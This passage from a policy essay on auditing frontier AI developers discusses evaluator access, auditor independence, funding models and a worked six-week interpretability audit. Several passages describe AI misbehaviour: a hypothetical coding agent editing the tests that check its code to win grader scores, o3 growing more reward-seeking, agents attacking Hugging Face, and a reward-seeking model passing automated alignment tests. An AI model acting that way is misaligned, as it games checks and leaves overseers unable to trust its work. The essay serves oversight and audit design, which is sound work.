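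Charnock and colleagues also want the developer to respond publicly to each report, stating which recommendations it will adopt and how. This would partly address Apollo's worry that findings will have little influence. Responding would be very little burden for the developer, so a refusal would be revealing.

They acknowledge that embedding takes up both sides' time and may slow other work, and they suggest standard contracts and a dedicated company contact to reduce the burden. They also acknowledge that developers may fear evaluators will find improprieties that could bring bad publicity or lawsuits. They propose to address this fear partly through clear procedures for publication, redaction and legally required disclosure. These can protect a company from unfair or careless reports, but they shouldn't be a way to avoid accurate ones.

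### Do the pilots keep the promise?

OpenAI's pilots do not give evaluators employee-level or employee-like access, and Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable." Mowshowitz is glad the pilots are happening and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September.

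Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots because employees "tell you what you're missing." Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches the team.

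The approval rule is hard to defend as protection for trade secrets, since the approved employees know them too. It probably discourages employees who want to raise a safety concern without the company knowing who raised it. Charnock and colleagues include messaging channels among the ways evaluators could gather information, and a channel that OpenAI did not monitor would solve most of this problem. OpenAI could still require confirmation before Apollo published anything.

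OpenAI's objection to giving evaluators access to Slack is stronger, because they would see customer information, legal advice and details of unrelated research. But this only justifies limiting which channels they can read. Final documents often leave out how staff reacted when a model failed a test. Evaluators would see this if they could read the safety and monitoring teams' channels, on a company laptop that doesn't allow copying.

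Gyges objected to Anthropic's plan in September, before the METR team started work. He argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke its authority at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. The comparison with banking, which Amodei had used himself, does fail on this point, because METR can act as a check only as long as Anthropic wants it to. A team of six also can't follow everything that happens at a company with thousands of models, experiments and AI agents in use. But Gyges went too far in concluding that METR could not be a meaningful check. METR had already found vulnerabilities that Anthropic had missed, and it has since published uncomfortable findings.

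Ahmad defended OpenAI, saying that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their relevance to key safety claims. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

These are fair reasons to start small, because a company that has never hosted outside evaluators will learn from a six-week trial what is missing from its contracts and which secrets its staff mention by accident. They are not good reasons to keep the same limits afterwards. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details.

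## Keeping auditors independent

Transluce will probably be negotiating a larger 2027 assessment with OpenAI while it is still writing its report on the first one. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, and the negotiations may well not change what it publishes. But OpenAI decides whether the next assessment happens, so readers have to rely on Transluce's integrity.

### Where the pressure comes from

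A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one, and auditors know that a harsh report may lose them their next contract. Credit ratings show a similar pattern. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

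Refusing the developer's money removes only some of this pressure. METR is funded by donations, but developers supply the access and free model use that it needs for its research. Auditors may also hope for a job at the developer, which can probably pay them several times what a nonprofit can.

Auditors are harder to keep independent when the audit needs access to the weights. A black-box auditor who quarrels with the developer can keep testing through an ordinary customer account, but an interpretability auditor who loses access has to stop, and may also lose months of work on tools that fit only that developer's models.

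Few people have the skills to audit AI models, and many of them learned those skills at a developer. Former OpenAI staff founded the auditing institute AVERI, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also used to work at OpenAI. Former employees know where to look, but they may still own shares in the developer. If an auditor owns $3 million of a developer's stock and an unfavorable report would cut the price by 10%, publishing it would cost the auditor $300,000. An auditor who cannot sell such shares should audit a different developer.

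### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions on three visits and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors presumably often skipped measurements.

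The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. About half carried on as before. The other half got a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
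4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges re-check some of the plants under the old system. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

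Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's work under the two systems, so the new system made the same firms more honest.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because they were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. For example, re-checks have little effect if auditors can still win customers by being known for leniency, and random assignment has little effect if the fee doesn't cover the work. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

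### What AI audits could copy

| In Gujarat | In a model audit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The vetting body draws from a pool of cleared auditors, and the developer can object with reasons | The pool may have only three or four members |
| Flat fee from a central fund | The same, fixed before the audit starts | Interpretability audits have no established price |
| Unannounced re-checks | A second team repeats some analyses on the same checkpoint, which a hash identifies | More outsiders need access |
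| Pay for accuracy | A bonus for correct answers on models with planted flaws | Real models have no answer key |

The first two would be fairly easy to adopt. Re-checks are harder because two competent interpretability teams can disagree about what a feature means, whereas the engineering colleges could measure the same chimney again. A second team could still check the factual parts of an audit, such as whether suppressing a pattern cut refusals from 98% to 80%.

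To test an auditor's judgement, the vetting body could occasionally supply a decoy without saying so. The decoy might be a copy of the model with a planted flaw, or a copy with unusual but harmless behaviour. An auditor who called every model safe, or every model dangerous, would soon fail. The developer would have to train the decoys, but fine-tuning a copy costs very little compared with training the original.

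The experiment also had a weakness, because plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their boilers more gently on the day. AI auditors face a similar problem if a model behaves better in tests than in normal use.

Better AI audits might change developers' behaviour less than better pollution audits changed the behaviour of plants in Gujarat. The regulator there could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but no American regulator can impose a comparable penalty on a developer when an auditor finds that its model deceives people.

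### Financial auditing after Enron

Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit put a lot of money at risk. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed the rules for auditors of public companies in several ways:

- A new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, decides which firms may do these audits, inspects their work and can fine them.
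- Auditors may not sell the companies they audit certain other services, such as bookkeeping or designing financial systems.
- The partner in charge of an audit has to hand over to someone else after five years.
- A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, instead of the managers whose figures it checks.
- If a member of the audit team becomes the company's chief executive or finance chief, the audit firm has to stay away for a year.

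Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

The evidence is most encouraging for inspections. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, comparing auditors the board could inspect with those in countries that did not let its inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and warned more often that a client might go bankrupt. The evidence on changing partners is weaker. Henry Laurion and colleagues (2017) found that companies uncovered more old errors after a new partner took over, but did not make fewer new ones.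 Gujarat's three-year limit did not produce honest reports either.

Inspections have not solved the problem. In 2023, the board's inspectors concluded that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. (The inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower.)

The inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the oversight board, and they obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. One of the leaks came from a board employee who was hoping for a job at KPMG. An organization that re-checks AI audits should therefore make its staff wait before joining an auditor or a developer, and tell very few of them which audits it will re-check.

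An oversight board would probably be the most useful feature to copy from financial auditing. California's planned register of AI auditors could become one if the state also inspected the auditors' work. The limit on selling other services to audit clients would also matter, since it would stop a company such as Goodfire from auditing models it had helped a developer fix.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

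Evaluators have proposed rules of their own. In September 2026, more than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). In short, the letter's five conditions are:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators have full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make any payment depend on the findings.
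2. **Several viewpoints.** Each developer hosts more than one organisation, and evaluators can say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Developers can redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
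4. **No retaliation.** Evaluators have protection from vengeful lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to staff one to one.

The Forum also has a standard, AEF-1, which sets out conditions like these as defined terms that an evaluator and a developer can adopt. It lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. Such terms can give readers assurances like the one at the start of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, one of the Forum's examples. METR states there that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

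OpenAI's pilots don't meet the conditions. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter, and two months later Transluce agreed to publish nothing about internal-only models. Agreeing may still have been the right choice, because a limited pilot can lead to better terms. But the agreement shows that a developer can ignore the letter and still find good evaluators.

The conditions also have two gaps. They allow redaction to protect intellectual property, which a developer could use to hide most of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of AI-driven research. The signatories don't say who should choose the evaluators, so a developer could meet all five conditions and still pick the most agreeable of the qualified organisations.

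### Who should pay

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Money is available immediately | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| A levy or pooled fund | No single developer controls the fee | Developers may control the fund |
| Government | No commercial pressure | Political pressure, and salaries too low for specialists |
| Philanthropy | Auditors can choose their own questions | A few donors can change their minds, or own shares in a developer |
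| Insurers | They lose money if the audit is wrong | They care only about losses they cover |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of these companies founded, would bring them together and provide the initial funding. Pooling the money is a good idea, but the Forum is the wrong body to host the fund because it is run by the companies that auditors would examine. Gujarat's system used a fund that the plants did not control.

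A levy set by law would avoid this. The accounting oversight board already gets most of its budget from compulsory fees on public companies, although those fees pay for inspections, not audits. Suppose continuous audits of six AI developers cost $5 million per developer each year. The levy would have to raise $30 million a year, or $36 million if re-checks added a fifth to the cost, which is a small amount for these companies.

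Philanthropy could cover that for now. Donors committed about $71 million to METR alone in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Most evaluators work with much less. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million for projects lasting up to two years. Donors can have conflicts too. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

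Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they pay when a model causes an insured loss. They would be more useful for common harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, than for catastrophes, since no insurer could cover the full damage of a catastrophe and insurers might prefer to keep a worrying audit to themselves and raise the premium.

A levy therefore seems the best way to fund audits that every developer should undergo. Donors could fund audits that nobody in authority has thought of or wants.

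### Publication as a test

Readers can check whether an auditor ever publishes anything the developer would dislike, which is useful because they can't see its motives. METR could not have published such findings in its early years. It did its first work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, so it afterwards asked people not to call the work an audit (*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*).

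Its recent record is much better. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim about the risks of automated research in its February risk report. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

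The three reviewers had read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples that the company had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic and could not have known it. The case also shows how much an auditor can learn without access to a model, since the reviewers had only the document.

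Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but even an unused veto does harm, because reviewers may soften their wording in advance and readers cannot tell whether other reviews were vetoed.

METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. This is good evidence of independence, because a lenient auditor has the most reason to side with the company when a result is close to a threshold, as Gujarat's auditors did.

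A public register would make the test fairer. The auditor would record each audit there when it starts, along with the date its report is due, and publish at least a short statement by that date. If no statement appeared, people would know to ask why.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can retaliate against an auditor by suing it or, more quietly, by not inviting it back. It can also punish employees who help the auditor. Three former OpenAI employees say the company did something similar to them, which OpenAI denies.

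The dismissals became public on 1 October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR's own investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

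According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR.

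Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it. Balesni said the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they said their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

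Outsiders can't tell who is right without the details. Both sides could be partly right, for example if Korbak broke a rule about what he could tell METR and the rule was unreasonable. OpenAI has kept working with METR since then, though it limits which employees Apollo Research can speak to freely.

Korbak, METR's main contact, says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Staff who hear this will be careful around the next auditor, even if OpenAI had a good reason. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

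Developers could prevent much of this by telling each contact in writing what they may share with the auditor. Before dismissing a contact during the audit or in the following year, a developer would have to give its reasons to an independent committee of the board. The auditor could also announce publicly that it had lost its contact. These measures would not protect an employee who really had leaked secrets, but they would make it much harder to dismiss a contact on a pretext.

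### Would strict rules leave anyone qualified?

One objection to these rules is that they would leave too few qualified auditors. METR has run pilots with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a ban on past dealings with a developer would exclude it from auditing most of the leading American companies. A ban on former employees would remove many of the people who know how these models work. The remaining auditors might be independent but lack the expertise to find problems.

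The EU has not settled how independent outside evaluators should be. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise on this question and on how qualified evaluators should be.

Strict rules reduced the number of financial auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that these were worse on average than the ones that stayed. Financial auditing could lose them without much harm, but AI auditing has perhaps a dozen serious organisations, and losing three good ones would weaken the field.

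The new system in the Gujarat experiment made existing auditors more honest without replacing them. This suggests that rules for AI auditors should be strictest about who chooses the auditor, who pays and who owns shares, because these can change without losing anyone's expertise. The rules can be more relaxed about where people used to work. For example, someone who left a developer less than two years ago could advise on an audit of that company, but not lead it or sign the conclusions.

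Extra re-checks can compensate for the remaining risk. If a second team normally repeats a fifth of an auditor's analyses, it could repeat half of them when the auditor has recently worked for the developer or hopes to do so again.

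## Four designs compared on one audit

Suppose a developer is about to release the hypothetical model from the earlier calculations, which has 100 layers and a trillion weights of one byte each. When the model works as a coding agent, it sometimes edits the tests meant to check its code. The developer thinks the model is just careless. Five outside interpretability researchers suspect that it has learned to seek high scores from automated graders, even against its users' interests. They have six weeks to judge whether it has this unintended objective.

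The suspicion is plausible. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model became more reward-seeking during training, and one of the main motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was to understand the scoring program. The question is also narrow enough for the time available. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate subversion more generally, over three times as many person-weeks as this audit has.

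### The plan for the six weeks

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the developer's training records, and give the model coding tasks that it can pass by cheating |
| 2–3 | Record activations in the current model and two earlier checkpoints, and fit probes for cheating |
| 4 | Suppress the patterns the probes found, count how often the model still cheats, and register a prediction |
| 5 | Test the prediction once, on new tasks |
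| 6 | Write the report |

The earlier checkpoints matter because a model may talk about its graders in the middle of training and stop by the end. Charnock and colleagues note that during one phase of o3's training, the rate at which it mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. Testing only the finished model's outputs is also risky. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called "Hacker-Opus", even though the model was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

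The team also needs to know how often its methods are wrong. Suppose it first tried its probes on 20 open models, found the planted objective in 7 of the 10 that had one, and raised a false alarm on 2 of the 10 harmless ones. If the team starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the developer's model seeks high scores, the probes would change that estimate as follows:

```
Probes find it:       0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 47%
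Probes find nothing:  0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈  9%
```

These numbers are invented, but real ones would probably lead to a similar conclusion. Probes alone would leave the team unsure whether the model has the objective, so the team has to be able to change activations in weeks 4 and 5. The audit would stop halfway under a design that allows only reading.

### The output budget

Assume that every design lets the team take out 10 MB a day:

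```
10 MB × 30 working days = 300 MB
300 MB ÷ 1 TB of weights = 0.03%
```

| What the team might want to take | Size | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 300 probes | 10 MB | 3% |
| 500 charts, as flat images | 50 MB (assumed) | 17% |
| 2,000 transcripts | 20 MB (assumed) | 7% |
| Code, logs and the report | 35 MB (assumed) | 12% |
| One sparse autoencoder | 66 GB | 220 times too big |
| All activations for a million tokens | 3.3 TB | 11,000 times too big |

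The first four items total 115 MB, so the team can take everything it needs for its report and still have more than half of the 300 MB budget left. The full budget would hold all the model's activations for only about 90 tokens, or a short paragraph. A thief who filled it with stolen weights would get 0.3% of the model, even after compressing the model to 100 GB.

A size limit still lets some activation data out. One layer's activations at the last token of 2,000 prompts total 66 MB, which the team could take out in seven working days. If the developer objects, the agreement should require raw activations of any size to stay inside. If a second team at another secure site needed the full recordings, someone could carry them there on an encrypted disk, the method Thiergart and colleagues would use for transfers above the limit.

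### A regulator approves the team

No existing law gives outside researchers this right, so assume a new one that copies the procedure and time limits of the Digital Services Act:

1. The team applies to the regulator, naming its question, the three checkpoints and each operation it wants to run. The regulator has 80 working days to decide.
2. The regulator orders the developer to give access. The developer has 15 days to object and propose an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to respond.
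3. If the developer still disagrees, mediation can take another 65 working days.
4. The developer prepares the machines, which takes two weeks (assumed).

The team therefore waits 18 weeks if the developer accepts the order and 35 weeks if the developer uses every step, not counting any lawsuit. If the regulator had cleared the researchers in advance and could decide in 20 working days, the wait could fall to six weeks.

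The regulator can reject the team and a court can suspend the order, but the developer cannot refuse the audit on its own. The team can use any method in the order, including gradients and fine-tuning, and must ask the regulator before using any others. We assume a levy on developers pays for the audit. The developer proposes redactions and the regulator decides on them.

This is the only one of the four designs that works on a developer that doesn't want an audit. But the developer's staff would probably tell the audit team very little, and if the developer plans to release the model in three months, the audit will start after the release.

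### A panel approves the team

In this scenario, the developer signed an agreement with an independent panel last year that covers every model the developer trains above a certain size. The team sends its proposal to the panel, which reviews the question blind and vets the researchers separately. The developer confirms that the checkpoints exist and sets them up in a secure room on its premises.

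Under the Yale project's targets of 30 days to decide and 30 days to provide the data, the team would wait about nine weeks. The wait could easily be longer, since researchers who used the drug companies' shared website waited a median of five months.

The panel approves recording activations, fitting probes and suppressing patterns, but requires the team to justify using gradients and fine-tuning separately. In their study of access levels, Charnock and colleagues warn that gradients, like activations, make a model easier to reverse-engineer. A single panel member could approve the use of gradients within two days (assumed).

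The developer pays the panel a fixed yearly fee, and the panel pays the team. The panel rules on redactions. The developer cannot veto an audit of a model the agreement covers, but it can end the agreement.

### Approved code runs remotely

The researchers stay in their own office and send programs to the developer's machines. The developer first has to build a secure interface, which takes perhaps 12 weeks. A later audit could start after about three weeks. Both figures are assumptions.

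Google's Gemini trial is the closest precedent. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides had to approve the code before it ran, and they fixed in advance who would receive the result. The audit should copy the rule about results, so that the developer cannot read a finding first and then withhold it. The approval rule is more dangerous in a long investigation, because a developer that would never publicly refuse an audit could still keep rejecting inconvenient programs.

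Speed is the other problem. If a person takes two days to review each result, the team can complete only 12 steps in a row during the 25 working days of weeks 1 to 5. The five researchers could follow five ideas at once, but that doesn't help when each step depends on the previous one. Releasing small results automatically would let the team take several steps a day.

Probes, gradients and suppression work remotely. Reading the training records is much harder because the developer may not want to send them. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This could save week 1, but the team would have to trust the summary. METR and Redwood Research had trouble with unreliable AI agents when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

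In this example, a foundation pays the researchers and the developer provides the computing. Because they receive only results that have passed a check, the developer has little left to redact at the end, and whoever runs the check effectively controls redaction.

### The team works inside the developer

The developer invites the team, negotiates a contract, vets the five researchers and gives them laptops and desks. METR's team had started at Anthropic by mid-October, five or six weeks after Dario Amodei's pledge. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI was planned to start about twelve weeks after Sam Altman's pledge. A wait of five to twelve weeks therefore seems realistic for a first placement.

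The team can use every method the contract allows and also investigate the cause of the problem. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, lists source code and training data among the things assessors may receive. The team could pick 200 of the model's training tasks at random and check how many give a high score for editing the tests. If 12 do, the true share across all the tasks is probably between 3% and 10%, and the developer knows what to fix. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of sampling and point out that such data is sensitive mainly in bulk.

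An engineer might also mention over lunch that the team changed the grader in March, which could save the researchers a week of looking through checkpoints.

The developer can refuse a researcher, a checkpoint or more time. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but needed extra visits to clarify questions and fill gaps in their data. The decision was up to OpenAI, which agreed. The developer also redacts the report, within whatever limits the contract sets. Donors pay the researchers, and the developer provides the computing (assumed).

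### The four designs side by side

| | Regulator | Panel | Remote code | Inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse | Regulator or court | Panel; the developer can leave the agreement | Developer, one program at a time | Developer |
| Methods | Everything in the order | Probes and suppression; gradients and fine-tuning need further approval | Probes, suppression and gradients, but no interviews | Everything in the contract, plus interviews |
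| What may leave | 300 MB, checked for the regulator | 300 MB, checked for the panel | 300 MB, with small results released automatically | 300 MB, checked by the developer |
| Who pays (assumed) | Levy on developers | Developer, through the panel | Foundation; developer provides computing | Donors; developer provides computing |
| Who may redact | Regulator | Panel | Whoever checks the outputs | Developer |
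| Wait before work begins | 18–35 weeks | 9 weeks, or 5 months if it goes badly | 12 weeks the first time, then 3 (assumed) | 5–12 weeks |
| Main weakness | May start after the release | Developer can leave | Slow exploration | Developer picks the team |

### Combining the designs

These designs can be combined. A regulator and a panel are ways of approving an audit, while a remote interface and the developer's office are places to do it. Either kind of approval could go with either place and any source of money. Three possible approvers (regulator, panel or developer), three places (the developer's office, a remote interface or a neutral data centre) and three payers (the developer, a levy or donors) make 27 combinations.

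Payment deserves more attention than developers and auditors usually give it. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help them. If this audit needed the same amount, and each researcher cost $8,000 a week (assumed), the bill would be:

```
Researchers:  5 people × 6 weeks × $8,000 = $240,000
Computing:                                  $400,000
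Total:                                      $640,000
```

Even if the developer provided only the computing, it would be paying for more than 60% of the audit. An auditor who refuses a fee, as Transluce does at OpenAI, still depends on the developer for computing, the larger expense. A fund for audits should therefore cover computing as well as salaries.

For the test-editing model, a good combination would be approval by a panel, exploration inside the developer, a final test by remote code, and payment from a levy:

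1. The panel picks five researchers from a pool of cleared auditors. With 20 working days to decide and two weeks to set up, the team waits six weeks (assumed).
2. The levy pays the full $640,000, so the developer cannot shrink the audit by limiting the computing budget.
3. In weeks 1 to 4, the team works in the developer's office, where it can talk to staff and see results immediately. Every Friday, it sends the panel a short account of its findings.
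4. In week 5, the registered test runs as one fixed program. The result goes to the team and the panel at the same moment, along with a hash of the weights.
5. In week 6, the team writes the report. The developer has five working days to propose redactions. The panel decides, and the published report marks each cut.

The developer no longer chooses the auditor, pays for the work or controls the report, but its secrets stay on its own machines.

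The best argument against this combination is that the developer can still end the audit early. Suppose that in week 4 the team suppresses one pattern and the model almost stops editing tests. The developer expects a damaging report, so it cancels the agreement or claims to have found a security problem. A contractual penalty of $50 million would not prevent this if delaying the release would cost $500 million. The Friday reports would help because the panel would already have the findings and could publish a statement, but the team would never run the decisive test in week 5.

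Only a public authority with legal power over the developer can fully solve this problem. A legislature could have the regulator step in if a developer leaves in the middle of an audit and order it to let the same team finish. In the EU, the Commission could perhaps appoint the researchers as its own experts and demand access, although this would take time and might not cover the earlier checkpoints. No American authority has a comparable power, so for now the combination would work in the United States only with developers willing to accept unfavorable findings. Even with those developers, it would be harder to manipulate than an audit by a team the developer chose.

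### Signs that an arrangement is failing

Outsiders can't watch an audit, but they can often tell from its published terms and reports that something is wrong. Four signs are especially worrying:

- **The developer keeps refusing requests without giving reasons.** A single refusal may protect a real secret. If the team asks for ten things and the developer turns down six without explanation, it is probably steering the audit. Transluce's report on its OpenAI pilot should let readers count, because it will list what the team requested and what OpenAI declined.
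- **The auditor can publish findings only about released models.** The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal ones. If the developer in this case decided to keep its test-editing model for its own staff, terms like Transluce's would stop the public from learning what the team had found.
- **Redactions remove the evidence and leave the conclusion.** METR and Redwood's agreement on the Hugging Face investigation let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* mentions that it left out some supporting context without marking every omission. An auditor can state that the cuts did not change its conclusions, as METR did there, but readers can't check this. If report after report asks them to trust the auditor in this way, the redaction rules are too broad.
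- **The auditors cannot say which model they examined.** Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute was unable to verify the final configuration of its safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own testing campaigns confirmed this, so outsiders had only the company's word. A report should give the hash of the weights and list the filters and hidden instructions that the team tested. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. If the developer retrains the test-editing model a week after the audit, the report no longer describes the model that customers are using.
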